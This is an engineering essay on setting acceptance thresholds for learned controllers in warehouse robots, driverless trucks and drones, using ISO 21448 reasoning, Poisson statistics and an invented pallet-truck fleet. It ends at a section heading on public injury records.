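# Setting safety and reliability thresholds for learned controllers in logistics automation

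## What an acceptance threshold is and where learned controllers work in logistics

An acceptance threshold is the highest rate of failure or harm at which an organisation will put a machine into service. Engineers have set such limits for lifts, brakes and aircraft parts for decades. Logistics companies now need them for warehouse robots, picking arms, freight trucks and delivery drones that run on learned controllers. A learned controller is software that chooses a machine's movements and is trained on data rather than written rule by rule.

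Training makes the threshold hard to set. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the classical machine-safety standards: designers specify the behaviour fully in advance, they can enumerate the faults, and they validate the machine once. Negri, who heads the robot safety centre at Amazon Robotics, argues that none of these holds for learned robots at Amazon's scale. This is a strong claim, and he has an interest in it because the paper proposes his own framework, which is still in development at Amazon. But it is hard to dispute that the first assumption fails. His example robot's perception software has 180 million parameters, and nobody can predict from reading them what the network will do everywhere in a warehouse. A company can, however, set a limit on how often the machine may go wrong and collect evidence that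 it stays below that limit.

### What the learned part decides

Amazon has the largest robot fleet of any organisation, with more than a million machines, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). The robots differ greatly, according to the technology outlet BTW Media. A Hercules drive unit follows a structured grid and carries shelving to a worker, while Proteus moves carts through space that it shares with people. Some learned decisions apply to many robots at once. DeepFleet, a set of AI models, coordinates traffic in the aisles, and Amazon says it has cut the fleet's travel time by 10%.

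*Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (Farrell, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system with a learned controller on each robot. At a top speed of 1 metre per second, the robot has 28 possible commands, which combine four forward speeds with seven turning rates. At every step, a trained model predicts where each command would take the robot, and a second network scores the predicted positions as safe or unsafe with respect to nearby people, robots and obstacles. The software discards the unsafe commands and picks the remaining one that best keeps up speed and approaches the goal. The training data came from about ten minutes of driving per type of robot and thirty minutes of walking by two pedestrians. That was enough for a demonstration, but such data may cover little of what happens in a working warehouse.

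Picking arms have to identify an object and find a way to grip it. Amazon's Sparrow uses AI models to recognise hundreds of millions of products. The newer Vulcan adds force sensors, which register contact as the arm reaches into fabric compartments. Amazon says these are about a foot square and hold up to ten items each. Vulcan works in Spokane, Washington, and in Hamburg. Hogg (2025) reported plans for further sites in 2026, but Infobae now gives 2027 as the date for wider use. Most picking failures, such as a crushed box, a wrong item or a jam, cost money but hurt nobody.

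Aurora Innovation hauls freight on ten routes across the southern United States in trucks with nobody behind the wheel (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). Its system identifies other vehicles and hazards, then chooses the truck's lane, speed and spacing. Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* describes one truck that let cars merge and another that changed lanes to leave room for a truck stopped on the shoulder. It also cites Aurora's own figure of more than 500,000 driverless miles by October 2026. In July, however, the truck makers PACCAR and Volvo had not fully approved operation without a human observer on board, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*.

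Walmart and the drone company Zipline operate 21 drone delivery sites in Texas and Arkansas and plan 300 more, according to Spiker in *Walmart Increasing Drone Deliveries To Hundreds Of New Locations*. The drone flies about 330 feet up and lowers the parcel on a tether. Zipline describes the flights as autonomous, but Spiker does not distinguish trained software from rule-written software, so anyone setting a threshold for the learned part would first have to identify it.

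### An invented fleet

Companies rarely publish the figures needed to follow one threshold from start to finish, so the following sections use an invented example. An operator runs 100 driverless pallet trucks in its warehouses. Each truck works 4,000 hours a year, for a fleet total of 400,000 vehicle-hours. A learned policy, which is a trained function that turns sensor readings into movement commands, steers the trucks and sets their speed. Each truck also has a safety scanner that stops it when anything enters a zone in front of it, whatever the policy commands.

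The truck fails to yield when it keeps moving towards a person instead of slowing down or stopping. This is the hazardous behaviour, and the harm is a serious injury to that person. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, warns that a mobile robot could drive into a worker much as a vehicle could. A failure to yield counts whether or not anyone gets hurt. If the policy drives on and the scanner stops the truck half a metre short of the person, the operator records one hazardous behaviour and no injury.

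### The controller and the safety function

The scanner is a safety function, a separately engineered protection that does not rely on the learned controller. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, an opinion piece in a trade magazine, argues that learned software may navigate and choose routes, but the system that stops the robot before it reaches a worker must follow fixed, verifiable logic and work even when the navigation software misreads the scene. Engineers grade such functions by performance level, a rating of how reliably they operate even when parts of them fail.

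Real designs do not always clearly separate control from safety. In Negri's baseline robot, a simple safety logic checks proximity and either lets the robot run normally or triggers an emergency stop. Yet in several of the dangerous cases he analyzes, the motion controller never commands a stop because the learned perception has missed the person. The same error thus sends the robot forward and removes the trigger for braking. He proposes a supervisor that monitors for unfamiliar inputs and degraded sensors and slows the robot in stages. As of March 2026, he had not scheduled its field trials.

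The risk to workers depends on both the controller and the scanner, so a threshold for only one of them does not determine that risk. In a hypothetical fleet, the controller fails to yield once in 1,000 vehicle-hours, or 400 times a year across all vehicles. If the scanner misses one stop in 10,000 and nothing else prevents a collision, the fleet has 0.04 contacts with people a year, or one every 25 years. With the same controller and a scanner that misses one stop in 100, it has four contacts a year.

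Multiplying the policy's miss rate by the scanner's is valid only if their misses are independent. A stack of pallets that hides a person from the policy's cameras may also hide that person from the scanner, and then the two fail together far more often than the product of their separate rates.

Scanners also leave some harms unaddressed. EHS Today describes a 2018 case in New Jersey in which a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent, sending 24 workers to hospital. The robot was operating as its designers intended, but nobody had built a protection against what it was carrying.

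The same caution applies to percentages. Under one of Negri's proposed criteria, the learned perception must detect at least 98% of hazards in 50,000 test scenarios. If each scenario holds one hazard, that permits 1,000 misses. That limit would be unacceptable for injuries, but it may be reasonable for one component backed by other layers of protection, depending on how often hazards arise in real work and what catches the misses.

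### From harm to failures to testing

The vocabulary for connecting these numbers comes mostly from road vehicles. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, deals with danger that arises when nothing has broken but the designers specified too little or the system performs too poorly. It applies to road vehicles in series production, so applying its reasoning to a pallet truck is voluntary. In the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, "failure" means that a component stops behaving as intended because of a fault. A policy that does not yield when it should may have no such fault, because it is doing what its training produced.

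The first quantity in the chain is the harm threshold, the highest tolerable rate of a stated injury or loss, which ISO 21448 calls the acceptance criterion. According to *Strategies to Define Reasonable Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets for SOTIF Assurance* (SOTIF abbreviates the standard's title), it is usually expressed as an acceptable number of deaths, injuries or damage events in a given number of hours or miles. One way to choose it is to compare the machine with a baseline, the injury rate of the present way of working. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) did this for vehicles by defining unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. (That is the original wording; the European Commission (2026) has since adapted several of the definitions.) The regulation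 also requires manufacturers to state their acceptance criteria and how they demonstrate compliance. Other principles for choosing a tolerable risk can give different answers.

An operator cannot steer by injuries alone, because a tolerable number of serious injuries is so small that a fleet may run for years without one. Hence the second quantity, the failure threshold: the highest tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour. Putze (2023), in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, maps the concepts that ISO 21448 places between a hazardous behaviour and harm, among them controllability (whether someone can still avert the harm) and severity. For the pallet trucks the relation comes down to this:

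serious injuries per hour = failures to yield per hour × share of those failures that end in contact × share of contacts that injure seriously

To find the failure threshold, the operator sets the left side of the equation to the harm threshold, estimates the two shares, and solves for the remaining term. The first share depends on the scanner, so changing the scanner changes the policy's failure threshold. For a picking arm, the operator can instead base the threshold on how many crushed boxes it can afford.

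The third quantity is the validation target, which is the amount and result of testing that counts as showing that a threshold has been met, such as a set number of hours with no more than a set number of failures. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) describes it as testing effort in hours or "representative miles", and it matters that the miles are representative. Because the validation target concerns evidence about the machine rather than the machine itself, a truck that meets its threshold can fail the test through bad luck, and a worse truck can pass.

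### Holding the limit everywhere

A fleet's average failure rate can hide a dangerous location. Suppose the invented fleet spends 95% of its hours in bright aisles, where the policy fails to yield once every 10,000 hours, and 5% on a dim loading dock, where it fails once every 200. The fleet averages about one failure every 2,900 hours, so it meets a limit of one every 2,000, but people on the dock are exposed to ten times the permitted rate. If the operator then moves more trucks to the dock, the average failure rate rises even though the software has not changed.

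The limit has to hold across the whole operating domain, meaning the sites, loads, traffic, lighting and other conditions in which the controller is permitted to work. Negri defines this domain for his example robot as speeds up to 2 metres per second, light between 1,000 and 10,000 lux, and no more than 40 robots in a zone. Robustness is the controller's ability to keep its failure rate low when conditions differ from those it trained on. In one of his scenarios, which is illustrative and not a measurement, the colour of the lighting shifts and perception accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months. Errors more than quadruple, although no part breaks and no alarm sounds. Nobody can test every combination of load, light and traffic, so an operator has to divide the domain into conditions that plausibly matter and check the limit in each.

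### Three sources for the numbers

Incident records show what has happened. They are the usual starting point for road vehicles, where *Contributing Factors* finds that current criteria rely heavily on databases of fatal accidents and studies of ordinary driving. Experts can say what they expect of a machine that has no record yet. They can also say what they would tolerate, but that is a value judgement and needs separate handling. A stress test, usually simulated, makes difficult conditions more frequent or more severe than in normal work, and so indicates what might happen in situations the fleet has not yet encountered. Because these sources provide different kinds of information, two of them can give different numbers without either being wrong.

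### Rates and rare events

A rate is a count divided by an exposure, and the exposure should fit the risk being measured. Spiker reports that Zipline claims more than 150 million miles of autonomous flight without a "major safety incident". Miles are a suitable exposure for the risk that a drone falls out of the sky, but deliveries would be better for the risk that a parcel lands on someone. Two pallet trucks may work the same hours but meet very different numbers of people, which is a reason to count crossings with pedestrians as well as vehicle-hours.

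For rare events the standard tool is the Poisson model. If events occur at a constant rate λ, and independently of one another, then the probability of seeing exactly *k* of them in an exposure *T* is

$$P(k) = \frac{(\lambda T)^k e^{-\lambda T}}{k!}$$

The product λ*T* is the expected count. Suppose an event happens in the invented fleet once in 100,000 vehicle-hours on average, or four times a year. Under the model, the probability of a year with no events is about 2%, and the probability of a year with seven or more is about 11%. A manager who saw no events one year and seven the next might look for a cause, even though the change could be due to chance.

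Both assumptions can fail for learned controllers. The rate changes when the lighting drifts, the aisles fill up in peak season, or the operator installs a new version of the policy. The events may not be independent either, because all 100 trucks run the same software. If the policy misreads a new style of safety vest, every truck will make that error in the same week. Counts then vary more than the formula predicts, and bounds based on it are too tight.

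A 95% confidence level means that a method of drawing upper bounds, used repeatedly, would place the bound at or above the true rate at least 95 times in 100. Under the Poisson model, the probability of no events is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls to 5% when λ*T* is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate after a period with no events is therefore roughly 3 divided by the exposure. For Zipline, that is one major incident per 50 million miles, provided that the company's undefined phrase covers everything a regulator would count. Saying that there is a 95% chance that this particular rate lies below this particular bound would also require an assumption about the rate made before seeing the data.

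After a year without a serious injury, the bound for the pallet trucks is 3 in 400,000 vehicle-hours. That record is not enough to rule out, at the same level of confidence, an average of almost three serious injuries a year across the fleet.

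## Turning a tolerable level of harm into a limit on failures

The operator of the hypothetical pallet trucks can set a limit on failures to yield only if everyone who counts them uses the same definition. The description "keeps moving towards a person instead of slowing down or stopping" does not specify how near the person must be or how much the truck must slow down.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

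Details like these can change which machine looks safe. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a learned controller for the J-turn, a stunt in which a reversing car spins 180 degrees. The controller's reported success rate of 90.11% covered only dry asphalt and one starting condition. The researchers ran 1,152 simulated trials that combined different weather, starting conditions and controller settings, and scored each trial in two ways.

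Under the scoring test supplied with the simulation software, a trial passed if the car's heading had changed by 180 degrees, give or take 25, by the end of the run and the simulator had raised no collision flag. The researchers' own test allowed only 10 degrees either way and ignored any rotation after the controller had handed back control. It also required the car to be barely spinning or sliding at the moment of handover.

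The two scores disagreed on 191 trials, or 16.6%. Of all the trials, 156 passed the software's score and 195 passed the researchers' test, but only 80 passed both. In 64 of the trials that passed only the software's score, the car had not completed the turn under the controller's command and had typically stopped near 158 degrees. Conversely, 73 sound trials failed the software's score because the simulator raised collision flags while resetting the scene. The setting with the highest pass rate by the software's score, 54.2%, had a reverse speed of 18 metres per second. By the researchers' test, the car did not complete the turn in any of 96 attempts at that setting.

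Most of the fall from 90% came from the unfamiliar conditions, not the scoring rule. With the original tolerance of 10 degrees, the car completed the turn in 18.7% of trials, and also requiring it to be settled lowered the figure only to 16.9%. That figure is not a success rate for ordinary driving, because the trials gave every combination equal weight, including settings at which the controller never works.

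The pallet trucks have a similar problem. If the log records only whether the truck stopped, the policy gets credit for every stop the scanner made. The operator should therefore score the policy's commands before the scanner overrides them. It might define a failure as an encounter in which a person is in, or moving into, the strip of floor ahead of the truck, and the policy has not commanded a speed below 0.3 metres per second by the time the truck is 2 metres away. Each such encounter counts as one failure, even if the policy repeats the wrong command many times a second. These figures are invented, but a real definition needs figures of this kind, and the operator has to set them before it sees any results.

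In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found that ISO 21448, the standard for road vehicles, uses the term "hazardous behaviour" throughout without defining it. They propose "behavior of the functionality which can lead to a hazard", and they stress that this includes omissions. One of their examples is an automated car that does not increase its distance from a truck with sheets of ice on top. By the same reasoning, a pallet truck that keeps its speed past the blind end of a rack behaves hazardously even if nobody steps out. Because this is not a failure to yield, the operator needs to count it separately and set a separate limit for it.

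### Choosing a tolerable level of harm

The limit on failures starts from the harm threshold, and choosing that threshold requires a principle as well as data. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted and automated driving* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists four principles that ISO 21448 offers for choosing it and describes the data each requires.

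| Principle | Rule | What the operator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable | Keep reducing the risk until a further reduction is no longer practicable | Which further measures exist, what they achieve and what they cost |
| At least as good as existing systems (often GAMAB, from the French) | Be no more dangerous than a comparable system already in use | The record or accepted limit of that system |
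| Minimum endogenous mortality | Add only a small fraction to the lowest natural death rate of any age group | That death rate, and how many people the machine puts at risk |
| Positive risk balance | Cause less harm than people doing the same job | The baseline, and how much the machine reduces it |

Positive risk balance is gaining the most attention for automated driving, according to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks for Automated Driving System Safety* (2023). For the pallet trucks, it would mean fewer serious injuries per hour than with manually driven trucks. If manual trucks are the only alternative, "at least as good as existing systems" leads to nearly the same limit. The two limits differ if the warehouse already runs older automatic trucks that follow fixed routes and hardly ever hurt anyone, because the new fleet could then be much safer than human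 drivers but less safe than the trucks it replaces.

A positive balance is also an average, so it can hide harm to one group. If the new trucks prevent ten injuries to drivers but cause five among order pickers, the balance is positive even though the pickers are worse off. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, and the developer is not neutral. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticises an industry white paper because its definitions seem to give developers "an outsized vote" on acceptability, although they also mention legal and social criteria. A warehouse operator has the same conflict of interest, because it gains from a loose threshold while its workers bear the injuries.

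"As low as reasonably practicable" does not supply a number. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes that applying it requires knowing how to control the risk and what level to expect, and adds that data on human driving may not fit vehicles that behave differently. The principle can be stricter than a comparison with the human baseline. If a cheap second scanner would halve the number of contacts, the operator has to fit it even when the fleet already beats human drivers. The principle can also be looser, because it allows a high risk when nobody knows a practicable way to lower it, so it needs a separate upper limit.

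Unlike the other principles, minimum endogenous mortality limits the risk to each person, however many machines surround them. Suppose the operator extends the principle from deaths to serious injuries and lets the trucks add one serious injury per 10,000 workers a year. If 500 people work among the trucks, the fleet may cause 0.05 serious injuries a year, or one per 8 million vehicle-hours. With ten times as many trucks around the same 500 people, the limit tightens to one per 80 million vehicle-hours, whereas a limit set by comparison with manual trucks would stay the same per hour.

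For most warehouses, it seems sensible to treat the baseline as an upper limit and then ask what further reduction is practicable. Where many trucks work around few people, the operator should also check the risk to each person. The invented operator uses incident records to set its harm threshold at one serious injury per million vehicle-hours. For the whole fleet, that is an average of one serious injury every two and a half years.

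### The step from injuries to failures

The simplest failure threshold would allow no more failures than the tolerable number of injuries. An example in ISO 21448 does roughly this for automatic emergency braking, as Betschinske and colleagues explain. It limits needless braking to the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions, as if every needless braking caused one. This is cautious, but it makes the limit much harder to meet and to test.

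The standard also gives a less severe method, which splits the share of failures that end in contact into two probabilities:

$$R_{HB} = \frac{A_H}{P(E \mid HB)\; P(C \mid E)\; P(S \mid C)}$$

Here $R_{HB}$ is the failure threshold and $A_H$ is the harm threshold. $P(E \mid HB)$ is the probability that a failure occurs in circumstances where it could hurt someone. ISO 21448 calls this "exposure", which is confusing because the word also means a quantity such as vehicle-hours. $P(C \mid E)$ is the probability that nobody and nothing then prevents the harm, and $P(S \mid C)$ is the probability that the result is a serious injury.

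Experts and tests supply the three probabilities for the pallet trucks:

- In 5% of failures to yield, the person stays on a course that the truck will hit. In the rest, the person is already walking clear.
- In 10% of those dangerous encounters, neither the scanner nor the person's own reaction prevents contact. This is far worse than the failure rate of scanner hardware, because it includes people who step out inside the truck's braking distance.
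- In 20% of contacts, the person suffers a serious injury.

The product is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001, so one failure to yield in a thousand ends in a serious injury. Dividing one in a million by 0.001 gives a threshold of one failure to yield per 1,000 vehicle-hours. This allows the fleet 400 failures a year, which is frequent enough to measure.

Operators can express the same limit per encounter. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing errors in automated driving, includes criteria that limit the probability of a hazardous behaviour in a given scenario. If four people an hour cross a pallet truck's path, one failure per 1,000 hours is one failure per 4,000 crossings. On a busy dock with 40 crossings an hour, the policy would have to fail no more than once per 40,000 crossings to stay within the same hourly limit.

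The calculation is simple, but its inputs are uncertain. If each of the three probabilities were twice as high as estimated, the threshold would be one failure per 8,000 hours. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the formula includes no confidence levels for its terms, so the result looks equally reliable whether the inputs come from a thousand staged encounters or from estimates made in one meeting.

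A subtler error is what Putze and colleagues describe as missing conditions. Suppose half of the dangerous encounters happen at low speed, where 2% end in contact and 5% of contacts injure seriously. The other half happen at high speed, where the figures are 18% and 35%. These average to the 10% and 20% in the calculation above. But 90% of contacts happen at high speed, so 32% of all contacts injure seriously, and the correct threshold is one failure per 1,600 hours. The operator must estimate the injury probability from the encounters that would end in contact, not from all dangerous encounters.

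The probabilities are also specific to one version of the policy. If an update removes half of all failures to yield, but only harmless ones in open aisles, the failure rate halves while the number of injuries stays the same. The share of failures that put someone in danger doubles from 5% to 10%, and an operator who keeps using the old figure will wrongly report an improvement in safety.

Finally, the calculation assigns the whole injury allowance to one behaviour. Where several behaviours can lead to the same harm, their contributions add up. If failing to yield gets half the allowance, and dropped loads and blind corners share the rest, the limit for failing to yield becomes one failure per 2,000 hours.

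### When the scanner and the policy miss the same person

The 10% in the middle of the formula depends heavily on the scanner. If the operator measured it by having people walk in front of trucks in ordinary aisles, the measurement leaves out the places where the policy and the scanner both fail.

Suppose that in a fifth of the dangerous encounters an obstacle hides the person from both the policy's cameras and the scanner. Only the person's own reaction can then prevent contact, and it fails nine times in ten. In the remaining encounters the 10% still holds. The overall probability that nothing prevents contact is

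$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$$

A fleet running at its limit of one failure per 1,000 hours would now cause 2.6 serious injuries per million hours. To meet the harm threshold, the policy could fail at most once per 2,600 hours.

The more an operator relies on the scanner, the more a small blind spot shared by the scanner and the controller matters. If the operator assumes that the scanner misses one dangerous encounter in 10,000 and doesn't count on the person to react, the formula would permit each truck one failure to yield every hour. If the controller and scanner shared a blind spot in 1% of dangerous encounters, there would be about 100 times as many serious injuries as the operator had calculated.

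Betschinske and colleagues accept redundancy as a reason for a looser limit only where the channels share no failure modes, or where the statistical model accounts for the dependence between them. They cite work by Berk and others that compares two models of vehicle sensor errors. The binomial model treats the sensors' errors as independent. In the beta-binomial model, the probability of an error itself varies, so a scene that is difficult for one sensor tends to be difficult for the others. The second model is closer to what happens when a stack of pallets blocks the sensors' view, but it requires an estimate of how strong the dependence is. The operator can estimate it directly by restaging the policy's known failures with a dummy and recording how often the scanner stops the truck.

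### Giving one learned component its share

The limit of one failure per 1,000 hours applies to the whole policy, but engineers may also need to set a limit for one trained part, such as a network that detects people in camera images. Pai (2025) derives such a limit in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* for an aircraft system that detects No Entry signs during taxiing and warns the crew. The pilots are still the main protection, so the safety assessment classifies a missing warning as a minor failure and allows a probability of one in 1,000 per flight hour.

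In a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, the allowance for signs that the learned component misses is 4 in 10,000 per flight. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves the allowance to 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. The network can examine 12 images before a warning would come too late. Ordinary software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six, so the component fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more.

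If the network misses each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of missing the sign is

$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

This equals 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai rounds down for safety and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image. The network is therefore allowed to miss the sign in one image in ten, although the component may miss only one sign in 5,000. The limit also depends on the voting rule. The network could miss the sign in nearly 18% of images if five detections were enough to confirm it, but in fewer than 9% if seven were necessary.

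All of this relief comes from treating the images as independent, but they show the same sign from nearly the same angle within a few seconds, so they are not independent. The network has no memory and always gives the same answer to the same image, so it will tend to repeat a mistake across similar images. If glare made it miss every image on one approach in ten, its average miss rate would be 0.1 per image, but the crew would get no warning on 10% of approaches, which is 500 times the limit.

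Pai knows this and argues that engineers can use the assumption to set the requirement but not to verify it. They must test the component on realistic, correlated sequences against every requirement, including the limit of 2 in 10,000 for whole signs. This defence holds as long as they run the test on whole sequences, because a team that tested only single images could pass a network that is useless on one approach in ten. Pai also says that the requirements are too optimistic because the derivation covers only missed signs and leaves out false detections.

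The same method applies to the pallet trucks, under the same condition. With one failure allowed in 4,000 crossings and the same vote among 12 images, the person detector could miss about 13% of images. But the operator would also have to score the detector on complete approaches to a person, because a worker in a dark jacket against a dark rack may be equally hard to see in all 12 images.

### What a performance level measures

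The scanner's performance level comes from a different scale, defined in ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems in machinery. The scale runs from a to e, and each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. For level d, a common target for robots that work beside people, the range is one in ten million to one in a million, according to *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026). Besides a low enough probability, the standard requires a suitable control architecture, ways of detecting faults, protection against a single cause disabling several parts, and measures against software faults.

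The required level comes from a risk assessment. Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues (2025), in *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment*, assess robots on construction sites by how severe an injury could be, how often people are at risk, how likely the event is and whether people can avoid it. The assessor grades each factor and reads a risk index from a flow chart. The factors resemble the terms of the ISO 21448 formula, but the index helps to rank hazards and does not give a failure rate.

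Driverless trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks* (ISO, 2023). Its scope includes automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots, so it would apply to the invented fleet. It contains requirements for detecting people in the truck's path and for the safety-related parts of the control system, as well as tests of person detection. According to the testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021), the performance levels of the safety functions depend on the hazards listed in the standard, and some of the truck's control functions rely on the brakes and especially on person detection.

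Level d limits the rate of dangerous failures from broken parts, so requiring a policy "at level d" can't replace the derivation. If the truck's scanner meets level d, the fleet can expect fewer than 0.4 dangerous scanner failures a year across 400,000 vehicle-hours, such as a dead receiver or an output that no longer triggers the brakes. A policy can mistake a crouching worker for a carton without any part being broken, and it will repeat the mistake whenever the same scene recurs. Duplication helps against broken hardware but not against this kind of mistake, because a second copy of the same software would make it too.

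Pai reports that aviation, for the same reason, applies numerical failure limits to hardware but relies on a rigorous development process for conventional software. He argues that a trained model can nevertheless have a failure probability, because the scenes it processes vary at random even though its output for each scene is fixed. This seems right, but that probability depends on the model's surroundings as well as on the model. If the operator moves the truck to a site where people often crouch, the policy's failure rate rises, while the failure rate of the scanner's electronics need not change.

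Thumm and colleagues have tried to bring learned perception within the band. Their system uses cameras to predict where a person's body will be, and a robot arm stops if it could reach that space. They put the probability of a dangerous failure below 9.5 in 10 million per hour, just inside level d, with 99.999% confidence. They call this "necessary but not sufficient", partly because the system has no redundant hardware. The confidence figure also applies only to a simulated workplace where a person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour, and the test movements all came from recordings of one person. If people spent twice as long in the robot's path, the estimate would roughly double and fall outside the band.

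### Limits set by cost

The limit on a picking arm's crushed boxes and jams has to come from their cost, because ISO 21448 adopts a definition of harm that excludes damage to property. If a hypothetical arm makes 600 picks an hour and fails on 1% of them, and each failure takes a worker one minute to clear, the worker spends six minutes of every hour clearing failures.

The same relation, solved for the failure rate, gives the threshold:

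$$\text{highest tolerable failure rate} = \frac{\text{attendance available per arm, in minutes per hour}}{\text{picks per hour} \times \text{minutes per failure}}$$

One worker looking after ten such arms would have 60 minutes of work in every hour. Since failures come at random, some arms would stand idle while the worker dealt with others. If the operator plans to fill half of the worker's time, each arm gets three minutes an hour, and the threshold is 0.5%. If the staffing plan then assigns each worker 20 of the same arms, the threshold falls to 0.25%.

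The worker's time may not be the main cost of a failure. If the worker costs €30 an hour, each one-minute failure costs €0.50. An arm that would save €12 an hour if it never failed can then fail 24 times an hour, or on 4% of picks, before it loses money. But if one failure in ten also destroys goods worth €15, the average failure costs €2, and the arm breaks even at 1%. An arm that drops an item and picks it up again four seconds later takes up no worker time, so the operator should count recovered drops separately from failures that need a worker.

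Break-even is only an upper limit on failures. It is worth making the arm more reliable as long as the improvement costs less than the failures it prevents. This resembles reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable, except that the operator both pays for the improvement and collects the benefit. When failures injure workers, the operator would save money by skipping an improvement while the workers got hurt, so cost may be a reason to tighten a harm threshold but should not be a reason to loosen it.

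The pallet trucks also need a limit on needless stops, based on labor cost, because a policy that stops for every shadow will easily meet the limit on failures to yield. If each truck makes one needless stop an hour and a worker takes two minutes to clear it, a fleet of 100 needs 200 minutes of labor every hour, which is full-time work for more than three people.

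## Deriving a threshold from past incident records

The invented operator derives its harm threshold of one serious injury per million vehicle-hours from the record of its manually driven trucks. It chooses a comparable activity, counts the injuries and vehicle-hours, calculates the injury rate with an uncertainty interval, corrects the rate for known errors and applies a safety factor. Deciding which injuries and hours to include is harder than the arithmetic, and some of these decisions can change the threshold by a factor of two or more.

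### The benchmark in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 follows this procedure in its example of needless emergency braking. As Betschinske and colleagues describe it, the engineer takes the distance that all vehicles travel in a year, *M*, and divides it by the number of rear-end collisions in that year, *A*:

$$B = \frac{M}{A}$$

*B* is the average distance that human drivers cover between rear-end collisions. The braking system must travel at least that far between needless interventions.

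Both statistics are uncertain, so the standard suggests dividing the upper bound for *M* by the lower bound for *A*. Suppose that vehicles in some country cover between 95 and 105 billion kilometres a year and have between 4,750 and 5,250 rear-end collisions. The middle values give 20 million kilometres between collisions, while the suggested bounds give 22.1 million. The second figure is the strictest threshold for the developer, because the machine must match the lowest human collision rate within those bounds.

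Two factors then adjust the benchmark. A safety factor above 1 makes the limit stricter. A second factor, below 1, allows for collisions that followed justified braking by a human driver, which the traffic statistics include but which aren't comparable with collisions caused by braking for no reason. Betschinske and colleagues add that a further factor could reflect the rear-end collisions that emergency braking fails to prevent, since the system should not be credited with preventing them.

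### The calculation for the pallet trucks

The closest comparison for the invented fleet is the operator's own manual pallet trucks, which carried the same loads in the same warehouses. The 150 trucks each ran 4,000 hours a year for five years, for a total of 3 million hours. In that time, nine people were seriously injured. Three were drivers who fell from their trucks or caught a foot against a rack, and six were people on foot.

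The operator excludes the three injured drivers from the count because a driverless truck has no driver to injure. Including them would raise the permitted rate by half, and the extra injuries would be to people on foot.

The operator should take the same care in counting hours. The example assumes that both fleets move for the same share of their working time. If the manual trucks stood still for a third of that time while drivers scanned labels, they moved for only 2 million hours and injured three people per million hours of movement. If driverless trucks hardly ever stand still, the operator should compare the two fleets' injuries per hour of movement or per crossing with a pedestrian.

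Injury counts alone can't settle a dispute about whether Amazon's peak periods are more dangerous, because exposure also changes when more people are working. *Amazon warehouse robots 'increase staff injuries'* (Up News Info, 2020) reports that Reveal, the Center for Investigative Reporting's news site, counted nearly 400 serious injuries in the week of Prime Day 2019 and called it the most dangerous week of the year. Amazon replied that it employs more people at peak times and that injuries per worker stayed stable or fell. But a Senate committee that used the company's internal data for 2019 and 2020 reported that peak periods had the highest weekly injury rates, according to *Amazon Prime Day is a major cause of injuries for warehouse workers* (Associated Press, 2024).

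Six injuries in 3 million hours is a rate of 2 per million. Under the Poisson model, the 95% interval runs between two expected counts, $\mu_L$ and $\mu_U$, that would make the observed six surprising in opposite directions:

$$P(X \ge 6 \mid \mu_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le 6 \mid \mu_U) = 0.025$$

The solutions are 2.2 and 13.1 injuries. Dividing them by 3 million hours gives an interval of about 0.7 to 4.4 injuries per million hours. With ten times the record, 60 injuries in 30 million hours, the interval would narrow to about 1.5 to 2.6. If four of the original six injuries had happened at the same blind corner, the injuries would not be independent, and the interval for the original record should be wider than the formula gives.

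Dividing this rate by a safety factor of 2 gives the harm threshold of one injury per million hours. Most of that factor is needed to cover statistical uncertainty, which leaves little room for errors in the hour count or changes in the warehouse. If the manual trucks injured only one person per million hours, they would have an 8% chance of injuring six or more in 3 million hours, so one per million is roughly the 92% lower confidence bound on the manual rate.

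ISO 21448's worst-case approach would start from the lower end of the interval, 0.73 per million, and apply the factor of 2. The resulting threshold of 0.37 per million would allow the fleet one serious injury about every seven years instead of every two and a half. With six injuries, the worst-case bounds make the benchmark almost three times as strict, compared with only a tenth stricter in the traffic example. Starting from the central estimate is defensible if the operator writes down which errors the safety factor has to cover, but a factor below 2 would be hard to justify for a record this small.

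Baselines also become outdated as safety improves. Amazon reports that the lost-time injury rate in its US warehousing operations fell by 79% between 2019 and 2025. A company that had improved as much but still used its 2019 rate would set a benchmark almost five times its current rate.

### Public records of injuries by robots

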